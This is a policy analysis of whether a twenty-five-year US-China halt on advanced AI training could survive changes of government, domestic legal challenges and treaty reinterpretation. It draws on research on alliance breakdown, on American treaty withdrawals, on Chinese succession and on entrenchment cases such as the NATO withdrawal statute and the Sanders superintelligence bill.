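Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between democracies had lasted longer than other alliances. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, objected that an alliance can be short without having been broken. They studied 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. Members broke 105 and agreed to replace another 75 with different commitments. The rest expired on schedule, ended when an outside power conquered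 a member, or were still in force when the data ended. The alliances that expired on schedule, on average, lasted the shortest time.

Leeds and Savun therefore estimated the risk of each kind of ending separately, using a version of the survival analysis described earlier. When they estimated the risk of a broken promise, they treated alliances that ended in any other way as censored.

| Condition | Change in yearly risk |
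|---|---|
| **Early end, by breach or renegotiation** | |
| A member's share of world power has changed by more than 10 percent | +88% |
| The outside threat to a member has fallen by more than 30 percent | +62% |
| A member's political system has changed | +53% |
| **Breach only** | |
| The members are democracies | −55% |
| The agreement also covers other subjects, such as trade | −62% |

Leeds and Savun define a change of political system as a shift of at least two points on a scale of democracy or autocracy, which an ordinary election does not cause. Only about twenty of the alliances joined two democracies, so the 55 percent figure is uncertain. The power result is discouraging for a halt because China's share of world output more than quadrupled in thirty years. A Chinese-American agreement would therefore probably pass the 10 percent threshold early and face the higher risk for most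 of its duration.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied ordinary changes of leader, using data on alliances from 1919 to 2001. They recorded whether each new leader drew support from different groups than the previous one. A change in supporting groups made broken alliances more likely in non-democracies but not in democracies. Smith (2016), in *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly*, found a similar pattern in how countries vote at the United Nations.

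*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the work to 2018 and covered alliances, UN votes, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were at least as steady as other countries in all four areas. But on trade, democracies also tended to change course when a leader with different supporters took over.

Gartzke and Gleditsch concluded that democracies were less dependable allies, based on whether allies joined the fighting when war came instead of how long alliances lasted. Democracies can also break commitments without a change of leader. *Paths towards coalition defection*, a study of democracies that left the Iraq War coalition early, found that a change of leader led to withdrawal only when the new government was on the left and faced no election soon. The leader who had sent the troops often withdrew them.

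### How far the findings apply to a halt on AI

An alliance usually requires little of its members until a war starts, and a leader who breaks it loses an ally's help. A halt would cost money every year, and a leader who broke it might gain an advantage over a rival. In this respect a halt resembles trade policy, which Mattes describes as a subject that voters care a lot about and where some people clearly gain while others lose. Trade is also where democracies were least protected against a change of leader.

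Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. Alliances between them are more likely to require only consultation, and their defence pacts more often limit when members must fight. A halt would have to be strict from the start, so it could not use such limited commitments.

Arms treaties between great powers are a closer comparison, though there are few of them. Democracies and autocracies tended to fail in them in different ways. The United States openly left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, whereas Soviet and Russian leaders broke the first two without leaving them. Russia's breaches and suspensions since 2007 all came while Vladimir Putin was president or prime minister, so his long rule did not make Russia a more reliable partner. An open exit from a halt would be less dangerous than a secret breach, because the other members would know they had to respond.

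### In, out, in and out of the Paris Agreement

Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in September 2016 without asking the Senate, where Republicans would have refused. The agreement came into force on 4 November, four days before Trump won the presidential election. In June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would leave and stop carrying out its commitments. Under the agreement's rules, he could not give notice until three years after it came into force, and then had to wait another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost to Joe Biden.

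Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again in February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. The United States was legally a member for almost nine of the agreement's first ten years, but for nearly six of those ten it had a president who wanted to leave.

The Paris Agreement survived the American withdrawal in 2020 because the other members could keep cutting emissions without the United States, and none of them left with it. A halt could not withstand a four-year American absence in the same way, because rejoining would not undo the training done in the meantime.

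*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that about half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later return. The United States has twice left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Arms treaties are harder to restore because a rival must also want to restore them. In 2021, Biden decided against rejoining the Open Skies treaty, and Russia left it that December.

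### Which American exits followed a change of party?

The United States has left international organisations more often than any other country, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The table lists twelve of the best-known US exits from treaties and organisations since 1975, with the date each was announced.

| Agreement or organisation | President who joined | President who left | Time since the White House changed party |
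|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Roosevelt (D) | Ford (R), 1975 | Almost 7 years |
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | Eisenhower (R) | Carter (D), 1978 | 23 months |
| UNESCO | Truman (D) | Reagan (R), 1983 | 35 months |
| ABM Treaty | Nixon (R) | G. W. Bush (R), 2001 | 11 months |
| Paris Agreement | Obama (D) | Trump (R), 2017 | 4 months |
| UNESCO | G. W. Bush (R) | Trump (R), 2017 | 9 months |
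| INF Treaty | Reagan (R) | Trump (R), 2018 | 21 months |
| Open Skies | G. H. W. Bush (R) | Trump (R), 2020 | 40 months |
| World Health Organization | Truman (D) | Trump (R), 2020; Biden reversed it | 41 months |
| Paris Agreement | Biden (D) | Trump (R), 2025 | Same day |
| World Health Organization | Biden (D) | Trump (R), 2025 | Same day |
| UNESCO | Biden (D) | Trump (R), 2025 | 6 months |

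Eleven of the twelve exits came during the first term after the White House changed party. Such terms make up about 34 of the 58 years since 1969, so about seven of the twelve would fall in them by chance. Trump also accounts for eight of the exits, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a change of party from the effect of one president.

Republican presidents signed all three arms treaties in the table, and later Republican presidents withdrew from them. If Trump signed a halt, his party might be more willing to accept it at first, but its future presidents would not necessarily feel bound by it.

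### Counting the changes to 2052

If a halt began in 2027 and lasted twenty-five years, Americans would choose a president six times. The presidency changed party in 11 of the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, or 58 percent. At that rate, it would change party three or four times during the halt, and the chance of at least two changes is about 95 percent.

The record of arms treaties gives a rough idea of how much each change of government would endanger a halt. The six post-war great-power treaties went through 20 changes of party in the White House between them: five for CFE, four each for ABM and INF, three for New START, and two each for START I and Open Skies. In three of those 20 cases, or 15 percent, the new president took the United States out during his first term. Counting Trump's refusal to renew New START raises this to 20 percent. By contrast, the new president withdrew both times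 the White House changed party while the United States belonged to the Paris Agreement.

If p is the chance that a new president from the other party leaves the halt, the chance that the United States stays through six elections is

(1 − 0.58p)^6

| Chance that a new president from the other party leaves | Chance that the United States stays through six elections |
|---|---|
| 5% | 84% |
| 15% | 58% |
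| 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 13% |

This calculation leaves out exits by presidents who succeed a member of their own party, as Ford did, and anything China might do. It also assumes that later presidents are no more partisan than earlier ones. Mattes worries that polarisation could make foreign policy less stable, particularly if a new government is mainly interested in "undoing what the other side has done". She has a similar concern about democratic backsliding, in which leaders weaken the courts and legislatures that restrain them.

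A change of American president could also help a halt, because a later president might be more willing than Trump to sign or rejoin an agreement. At the White House summit in September 2026, Trump defended unrestricted development while Xi Jinping showed some openness to setting boundaries, according to The Business Times' *Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit as Trump resists curbs* (2026).

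### After Xi

Xi is 73 and has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012. In 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader without an obvious successor in the party's top committee. The next party congress, due in 2027, could give him a fourth. He would be 99 in 2052, so a twenty-five-year halt would almost certainly span at least one succession. The party has changed its formal leader six times in the 77 years since it took power, about once every thirteen years, which suggests about two changes during the halt.

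The risk in China would therefore arrive later and less regularly than in the United States. If Xi stayed until he was 82, Mao Zedong's age when he died, he would leave in about 2035, after two more US presidential elections. China's position might hardly change for eight years and then change quickly. Within a month of Mao's death in 1976, his successors had arrested his closest allies, and by the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was abandoning Mao's economic policies.

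The findings on alliances suggest that the halt's survival in China may depend on whose support the next leader needs. A successor chosen by Xi who relied on the same officials might keep the halt out of loyalty or habit. One who needed the army's support in a contested succession would find it harder to defend limits that benefited the United States. Still, new leaders sometimes accept restraints that their predecessors rejected. Mao's government denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China joined it in 1992.

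Hong Kong shows how a long Chinese promise can weaken without a change of regime. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong's social and economic systems would remain unchanged for fifty years after its return in 1997. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty no longer had any practical significance. In 2020, 23 years into the fifty, Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, which Britain called a clear breach. China denies this and says Britain has no right to interfere. A halt would have one protection that the Hong Kong agreement lacked, because the United States could respond to a Chinese breach by resuming its own AI development.

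A collapse of Communist rule in China is less likely than a succession. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that measures democracy, puts the yearly risk of breakdown at about 10 percent for an otherwise average regime that only one social group supports, and at less than 4 percent for one that ten or more groups support. China's government has lasted 77 years, so its risk is probably well below these averages. But even at 1 percent a year, it would have a 22 percent chance of falling within twenty-five years. The treaty might survive such a collapse. The Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's alliances in 1917, but Leeds and Savun note that Russia's new government promised in 1991 to honour all the Soviet Union's international agreements.

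### Signs that a government may leave

A public threat to leave is by itself weak evidence that a government will leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments carry out about 10 percent of their threats to leave international organisations. They see most threats as attempts to win better terms. Trump, for example, threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018, and the United States stayed after obtaining lower costs. For regional organisations, Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats and over 50 exits since 1945. Even if every exit followed a threat, more than half of the threats would not have led to an exit.

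Formal steps are stronger signs that a government may withdraw. The United States passed a missile-defence law in 1999, two years before it announced its exit from the ABM Treaty. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the United States belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). Eleven months later he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Unpaid contributions and blocked appointments can also show that a government has lost interest. The United States stayed in the World Trade Organization but stopped its appeals court from working by blocking new judges.

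Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find that countries are more likely to leave when their policies have moved away from those of other members or when they are losing power relative to them. A rising country has a reason to wait, since it can expect to bargain from a stronger position later. The United States might therefore be more likely than China to withdraw from a halt if China's economy kept gaining on it.

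China would give outsiders fewer signs. They could watch whether officials who negotiated the halt lost their posts, whether party documents stopped mentioning human control of AI, and whether the armed forces took over civilian AI laboratories. None of these would prove that China planned to leave the halt, but several of them within a year of a succession would be a reason to increase inspections.

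### Winning over the opposition before signing

In 1919 Woodrow Wilson took no senators with him to negotiate the Treaty of Versailles, although Republicans had just won control of the Senate. The Senate rejected the treaty, and the United States never joined the League of Nations. In 1948 Harry Truman's officials worked with Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, before they negotiated the North Atlantic Treaty. NATO has since survived eleven changes of party in the White House. When Donald Trump threatened to leave it, members of both parties in Congress voted to support the alliance. NATO also gave the United States benefits that a halt might not, so Vandenberg's involvement is not the only reason the alliance has lasted.

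The arms treaties suggest that early support from both parties helps an agreement last for a time. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5, and senators from both parties had observed the INF talks. Each treaty survived three changes in the president's party, but a president withdrew after the fourth, when most of the senators who had voted for it had left the Senate. The United States left the Paris Agreement, which Obama never put to a Senate vote, after the first such change. Formal ratification may matter less than the support behind it, since Leeds and Savun found that members were no less likely to break ratified alliances than informal ones.

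Forlini reported that in September 2026 Sam Altman suggested Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety. That might tempt them to sign, but an American opposition party would have little reason to protect Trump's achievement. If opposition leaders saw the same intelligence as the president, helped choose the limits and shared the credit, they would find it harder to campaign against the agreement. If that reduced the chance of a new president withdrawing from 20 to 5 percent, the chance of the United States staying through six elections would rise from 48 to 84 percent. No study has measured how large the reduction would be.

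China has no legal opposition to consult, so its negotiators would have to involve people who might hold power after Xi, including senior officers and younger members of the party leadership. Xi might resist this, because an autocrat who gives possible successors a prominent role makes them more dangerous to him.

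## Writing the halt into domestic law

Winning over the opposition helps only while those politicians stay in office. A law can outlast them, so the founders of a halt might also try entrenchment, which means making a commitment in domestic law that later governments would find hard to undo. The table lists six ways to do this in the United States, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Legal form | What it takes to adopt | What it takes to undo |
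|---|---|---|
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | A later president's decision |
| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | In practice, a president's decision |
| Statute with criminal penalties | Majorities in both houses, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature | Another statute, or a president who stops enforcing it |
| Dedicated agency | A statute and yearly funding | Another statute, or cuts to its staff and money |
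| Rule that Congress must approve withdrawal | A statute | Another statute, or a president who ignores the rule and gets away with it |
| Constitutional clause | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | The same again |

### What each form adds

Trump could leave the Paris Agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without anyone's permission because Obama had joined both by executive action. A president might not be able to join a halt that way, because a 1961 law bars the president from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except by treaty or with Congress's authorisation. A president could argue that a training run is not an armament, but senators who wanted a vote would point to the military uses of AI.

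A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate if every senator attends, so a president whose party held 53 seats would have to win over 14 senators from outside it. On its own, a treaty would not stop a company from training a model. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Only Congress can create a federal crime.

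Another advantage of a criminal statute is that a president cannot repeal it. If a president withdrew the United States from the halt treaty, a statutory ban on large training runs would still apply to American companies. Repeal would usually take 60 votes in the Senate, because 41 senators can block most bills, and no party has held 60 seats since early 2010.

The weak point of a domestic ban on training is that a president could decline to enforce it, as happened with TikTok. In 2024 Congress voted to ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and renewed the order several times that year while he arranged a sale. Unless the outgoing president had issued pardons, companies that broke a training ban could still be charged under the next one, because federal prosecutors usually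 have five years to bring charges.

An agency gives a halt a permanent staff who know the subject and can raise the alarm. But a government can close an agency as part of a bargain over something else. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, lost its independence in 1999, when it was merged into the State Department. Senator Jesse Helms had pressed for the merger, and Bill Clinton agreed to it in April 1997, days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms had been obstructing. A determined president may not need a bargain. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down most of USAID, the foreign aid agency, without waiting for Congress to repeal the law that established it.

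### Who can end a treaty in the United States

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but contains no rule for ending one. The Dispatch describes the conventional view that this leaves the decision to end a treaty to the president.

The Supreme Court has had one chance to settle whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. In December 1978 Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled for them, an appeals court ruled for Carter, and in December 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* without hearing argument. No single reason won a majority. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one that judges should leave to Congress and the president. Lewis Powell thought it was premature because Congress as a body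 had not opposed Carter. William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because presidents decide which foreign governments to recognise. Persuasion's *Can Congress Prevent Trump From Exiting NATO?* recounts a later suit over the ABM Treaty, which the congressman Dennis Kucinich and thirty colleagues brought in 2002 and also lost.

In December 2023 Congress took the step that Powell had found missing. Section 1250A of its annual defence law forbids the president to suspend, end or leave the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty*. It was the first statute to bar a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally, and the Service knew of no other. Congress also barred spending on a withdrawal, according to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, by the lawyer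 who first proposed the rule. But legislators dropped a provision that would have let Congress's own lawyers go to court.

Judges might now agree to hear such a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* points to a more recent Supreme Court ruling that courts should decide whether a president may defy a statute on constitutional grounds. That dispute was about whether Americans born in Jerusalem could have "Israel" printed in their passports, and when the case returned to the Court in 2015, the president won. Judges could likewise hear a case about NATO and then let the president withdraw.

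Government lawyers have already argued that Congress cannot interfere with a president's decision to leave a treaty. A 2019 law required the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. In May 2020 the administration gave notice without waiting. The Justice Department later published an opinion that the requirement was unconstitutional, and the withdrawal went ahead.

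A challenger would also need standing, the right to sue over an injury of their own. Individual legislators usually lack it, and *Two Paths to Congressional Litigation Against the Executive Branch* (Nash, 2026) examines whether Congress itself has it. Private plaintiffs would be hard to find for a halt, because the injury would be a risk that everyone shares. Lawyers at a discussion summarised in Brookings' *Envisioning the legal fight over NATO withdrawal* treated remedies as a separate problem. That problem would be severe for a halt, because rivals could start training as soon as they received the American notice of withdrawal, and a court victory might come too late.

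The NATO rule has had one partial test. In April 2026 Trump said he was "absolutely" considering leaving the alliance (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). By October he had not given notice, though the rule may not be the reason. On 24 September a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to strengthen the protection, under which any withdrawal would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*, 2026).

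A similar rule for a halt could make a US exit much less likely. Suppose that, without the rule, 20 percent of presidents who take over from the other party would leave, and that the rule would stop half of them. The chance that the United States stays through six elections would then rise from 48 to 70 percent. The one-half figure is a guess, and much depends on how many votes an exit requires. Since 1952, nine of the eleven presidents who took over from the other party began with their own party in control of both houses, so a rule requiring only a simple majority would have let most of them leave. None had two-thirds of the Senate. Even a president who could not leave might turn inspectors away, just as one who stayed in NATO could refuse to send troops.

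### Law in China and Britain

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, the power to ratify and end important treaties. It does not settle whether treaties override domestic law, so China usually carries them out through laws and regulations, such as its 1995 rules on controlled chemicals. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires China to fulfil treaties in good faith, but not in ways that harm its sovereignty, security or public interests, an exception broad enough to cover almost any decision to stop complying.

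Chinese law restrains companies much more than it restrains the party's leaders. In November 2020 regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. A Chinese ban on training could stop companies as abruptly. But no court can overrule the party's leaders, and they can rewrite the constitution at will. In 2018 the legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the constitution's limit on presidential terms.

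American senators could therefore object that a halt would bind the United States by law but China only by its word. China's word may still have some value. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has kept that promise without a statute. But that promise has required China to give up little, and a halt would require it to give up a lot. The threat to resume training would still be better protection for the United States.

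British law also offers formally weak protection, because no parliament can bind the next. Under a 2011 act, an early election normally needed the votes of two-thirds of MPs. When Boris Johnson failed to get them in 2019, Parliament set an election date through a short new law passed by simple majority, and in 2022 it repealed the 2011 act. Still, a statute can change who decides whether to leave a treaty. British ministers can generally leave treaties on their own authority, but in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that they could not start leaving the European Union without an act of Parliament, because leaving would change domestic law.

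### How entrenched restraints have fared

New Zealand's nuclear-free law has lasted since 1987, although a simple majority in Parliament could repeal it. In 1985 the Labour government refused a visit by an American destroyer because Washington would not disclose whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and the next year the United States suspended its promise to defend the country. Parliament wrote the policy into law in June 1987, banning nuclear weapons and visits by nuclear-powered ships, with prison terms of up to ten years. The opposition National Party had disliked the ban, but voters supported it, so the party accepted it before winning the 1990 election. National has governed for long periods since then and has kept the law for fear of losing votes.

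Austria wrote its ban on nuclear power into its constitution. In 1978 it had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and 50.5 percent of voters chose not to switch it on. Parliament then banned nuclear power by ordinary law, and in 1999 it added a constitutional ban on nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons. Changing that ban takes a two-thirds vote in the lower house. The ban still stands, and keeping it has been fairly cheap because Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower.

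The American law on chemical weapons has also lasted. Congress passed it in October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the convention. Making or owning such weapons became a crime punishable by up to life in prison. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. But Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, which the convention does not allow. The Supreme Court also narrowed the law in *Bond v. United States* (2014). It overturned the conviction of a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, because it doubted that Congress had meant to cover a local assault. Judges might read a vaguely worded AI crime just as narrowly.

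Two other restraints ended despite stronger legal protection. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the sale of alcohol in the United States, took effect in January 1920. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had drafted it, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. The states completed repeal in December 1933. Millions of people had kept drinking, and in the Depression governments wanted the taxes and jobs that legal alcohol would bring.

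In 2009 Germany added a debt brake to its constitution, which limited the federal government's structural deficit, the part that does not come from a weak economy, to 0.35 percent of GDP. Friedrich Merz campaigned in early 2025 on keeping it and won the election on 23 February. Five days later Trump quarrelled with Ukraine's president on television, and Germans began to doubt that the United States would protect them from Russia. On 18 March the outgoing parliament exempted most defence spending above 1 percent of GDP, with more than 500 votes in favour and 489 needed. Merz used the old parliament because parties that might have blocked the change were about to hold more than a third of the seats in the new one.

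The German case is the more worrying one for a halt. Supermajority rules protect a restraint from a new government with a narrow majority and from a slow loss of interest. In Germany, they did little against an alarm that most parties shared, and fear of a rival's secret AI programme could cause similar alarm.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* noted that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development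 if it outran their safeguards, and accused them of doing nothing meaningful to back up those promises.

Sanders and Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. A new cabinet department would monitor advanced systems, supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and work with the State Department towards an international ban.

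The bill would also pause the development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the MIRI draft's cap. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

Although the sponsors call the ban permanent, a later Congress could repeal it like any other law. The pause would be even easier to end, because a president could appoint a secretary who issued lenient rules. In March, Sanders had proposed a stricter test in a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that keeps the moratorium in force until a later law expressly ends it. The ban's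 definition of superintelligence could also cause trouble in court. It would cover a system that merely matched people across many tasks, which falls well short of what most researchers mean by the word, so companies might argue that the ban covered products already on sale.

A bill that U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025 takes a milder approach. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing advanced systems, or pay at least $1 million a day.

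Several AI company employees, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the Sanders bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that the bill did not yet have a number, and that the head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

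Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet that objection by passing the ban now but having it take effect only when China adopts an equivalent one. This would also give American negotiators something definite to offer.

### Binding people not yet born

Entrenching a law makes it hard for later voters to change, even if most of them want to. Thomas Jefferson objected to this in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that every law should expire by then. Madison replied that some decisions, such as borrowing to repel an invasion, benefit later generations, and that letting every law expire would cause chaos.

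Americans live longer than they did in Jefferson's time, and most adults in the twenty-fifth year of a halt would have been adults when it began, so a ban of that length comes close to satisfying his concern about consent. Chinese citizens, however, would have had no vote on starting or ending it.

Madison's point is stronger for AI than it was for debt, because a generation that allowed an uncontrollable superintelligence would also be deciding for everyone after it, and no later vote could reverse that. But this reply persuades only people who think the risk is substantial. A mistaken halt would also do permanent harm, because patients would die waiting for better medicine.

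The legal form of the halt affects how hard it would be to correct a mistake. If researchers solved the safety problem in year twelve, a majority could quickly amend an ordinary statute. Repealing a constitutional amendment would require ratification by 38 states, so the 13 smallest, with less than 5 percent of the population, could keep the ban in place. Drafters could reduce this risk by putting only the duty not to build superintelligence in the constitution and leaving the technical thresholds to ordinary law.

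A sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it, gives later voters the most control. It also adds a point of failure at every renewal. If each vote had the same independent chance of success, a law would reach its twenty-fifth year with these probabilities:

| Chance that each renewal succeeds | Renewal every 5 years (4 votes) | Renewal every 10 years (2 votes) |
|---|---|---|
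| 95% | 81% | 90% |
| 90% | 66% | 81% |
| 80% | 41% | 64% |

An expiry date would add to the other risks a halt faces. The American ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit and lapsed in September 2004, although polls found that about two-thirds of the public wanted to keep it. Congress renewed the temporary parts of the Voting Rights Act four times between 1970 and 2006, but the Supreme Court disabled the most important of them in 2013, partly because Congress had kept renewing a formula based on decades-old data.

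A review clause requires legislators to reconsider a law, but the law continues if they do nothing. It weakens durability much less than an expiry date would, but the review often achieves little. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider ending each emergency declared by a president. Neither house voted on whether to end one until 2019, and the emergency Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

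The law could require a recorded vote every ten years on whether to end the ban, which would continue unless the vote passed. Legislators could not let it lapse by accident or avoid taking a position. But opponents would know years ahead when to concentrate their money, and a vote held in a year of alarm about China could turn out as the German one did.

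## Weakening a halt through reinterpretation and exemptions

A government can weaken a treaty without withdrawing from it or openly violating it. It can reinterpret the text, obtain an exemption, let new technology make a fixed limit obsolete, or stop enforcing the rules. Opponents find this harder to fight than a withdrawal because it has no notice period and often no clear date.

### Rereading the ABM Treaty

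In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear missiles useless. Many ideas in the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, relied on lasers and other weapons in space, but the ABM Treaty banned even developing or testing space-based defences. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ban did not cover new technologies.

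Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, made the argument. In 1972 the two sides had added an agreed statement that they would discuss limits on defences based on "other physical principles" if any appeared. Sofaer concluded that until then both sides were free to develop and test such defences. He also relied on classified American negotiating papers, which the public could not check.

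In a directive that month, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but told the programme to keep to the narrow one. This restricted the programme little at first. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze thought the planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted within the narrow reading, according to a memorandum that the State Department later published. But at a later meeting, officials asked Reagan to restructure the programme around the broad reading, which they now called the "Legally Correct Interpretation", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*.

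*The Treaty Power* describes the Senate's response, but its account is not neutral. Joe Biden was the senator who proposed the response, and his co-author, John Ritch, worked for the Foreign Relations Committee. Sofaer had argued that a president need honour an earlier administration's explanation of a treaty only if the Senate had "generally understood", "clearly intended" and "relied upon" it. Biden and Ritch objected that senators rarely discuss points on which everyone agrees, so this test would make the least disputed parts of a treaty the easiest to reinterpret.

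Congress first used its control of funding, when Senators Carl Levin and Sam Nunn added a clause to the 1987 defence bill that blocked any test only the broad reading would allow. The Senate then turned to the INF Treaty, which Reagan wanted to bring into force at his Moscow summit with Gorbachev. In May 1988 it voted 72 to 27 for a condition that the United States must interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it when the Senate gave its consent. Any different reading would need the Senate's approval or a new statute. Reagan ratified the treaty and then wrote to the Senate disputing the condition. In 1993 the Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty (Malamud, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*, 1993).

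The Senate won, but its condition binds only American presidents. China has no independent legislature that could impose one on its leaders. The condition would also do little if the two governments secretly agreed to loosen a treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee saw this danger in 1988, when it imagined Reagan's successor and Gorbachev agreeing on a new meaning for the INF Treaty.

In an AI halt, the word most likely to cause such a dispute is "training". Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. They exclude methods that do not change the parameters, such as rewording the instructions to a finished model. Without this exception, ordinary use would count as training. But developers also get better results by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer, and Scher and colleagues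 acknowledge early signs that progress is coming to depend less on large training runs. If that continued, a government could comply with the limits on training while its AI systems kept improving. Negotiators in 2027 might think the meaning of "training" too obvious to discuss, and Sofaer's test left such points unprotected.

### Whales, reactors and pesticides

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. Its rules exempted members that objected in time, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did. Japan withdrew its objection in 1987, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then began killing whales under a clause that lets each government issue permits for scientific research. Iceland, which had not objected, also hunted under scientific permits. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined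 in 2002 with a reservation that let it resume commercial hunting.

The IWC's *Total catches* shows how these exemptions grew:

| Country and legal basis | Early catch | Later catch |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, scientific permits, Antarctic only | 273 in 1987/88 | 866 in 2005/06 |
| Norway, objection | 157 in 1993 | 647 in 2003 |
| Iceland, reservation | 8 in 2006 | 206 in 2009 |

Japan killed more than 12,700 whales under scientific permits between 1987 and 2009. Indigenous hunters in Alaska, Greenland and elsewhere also have an exemption, but their catch hardly grew. It averaged about 350 whales a year from 1986 to 2014 and was 355 in 2014. This is probably because the IWC sets the indigenous limits, whereas Japan set its own scientific quotas.

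Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. The ruling came twenty-six years after the first scientific catches. Japan stopped its Antarctic hunt for one season and then resumed it under a new programme. In 2018 the IWC voted down Japan's proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan left the IWC in June 2019 and has since hunted commercially, but only in its own waters.

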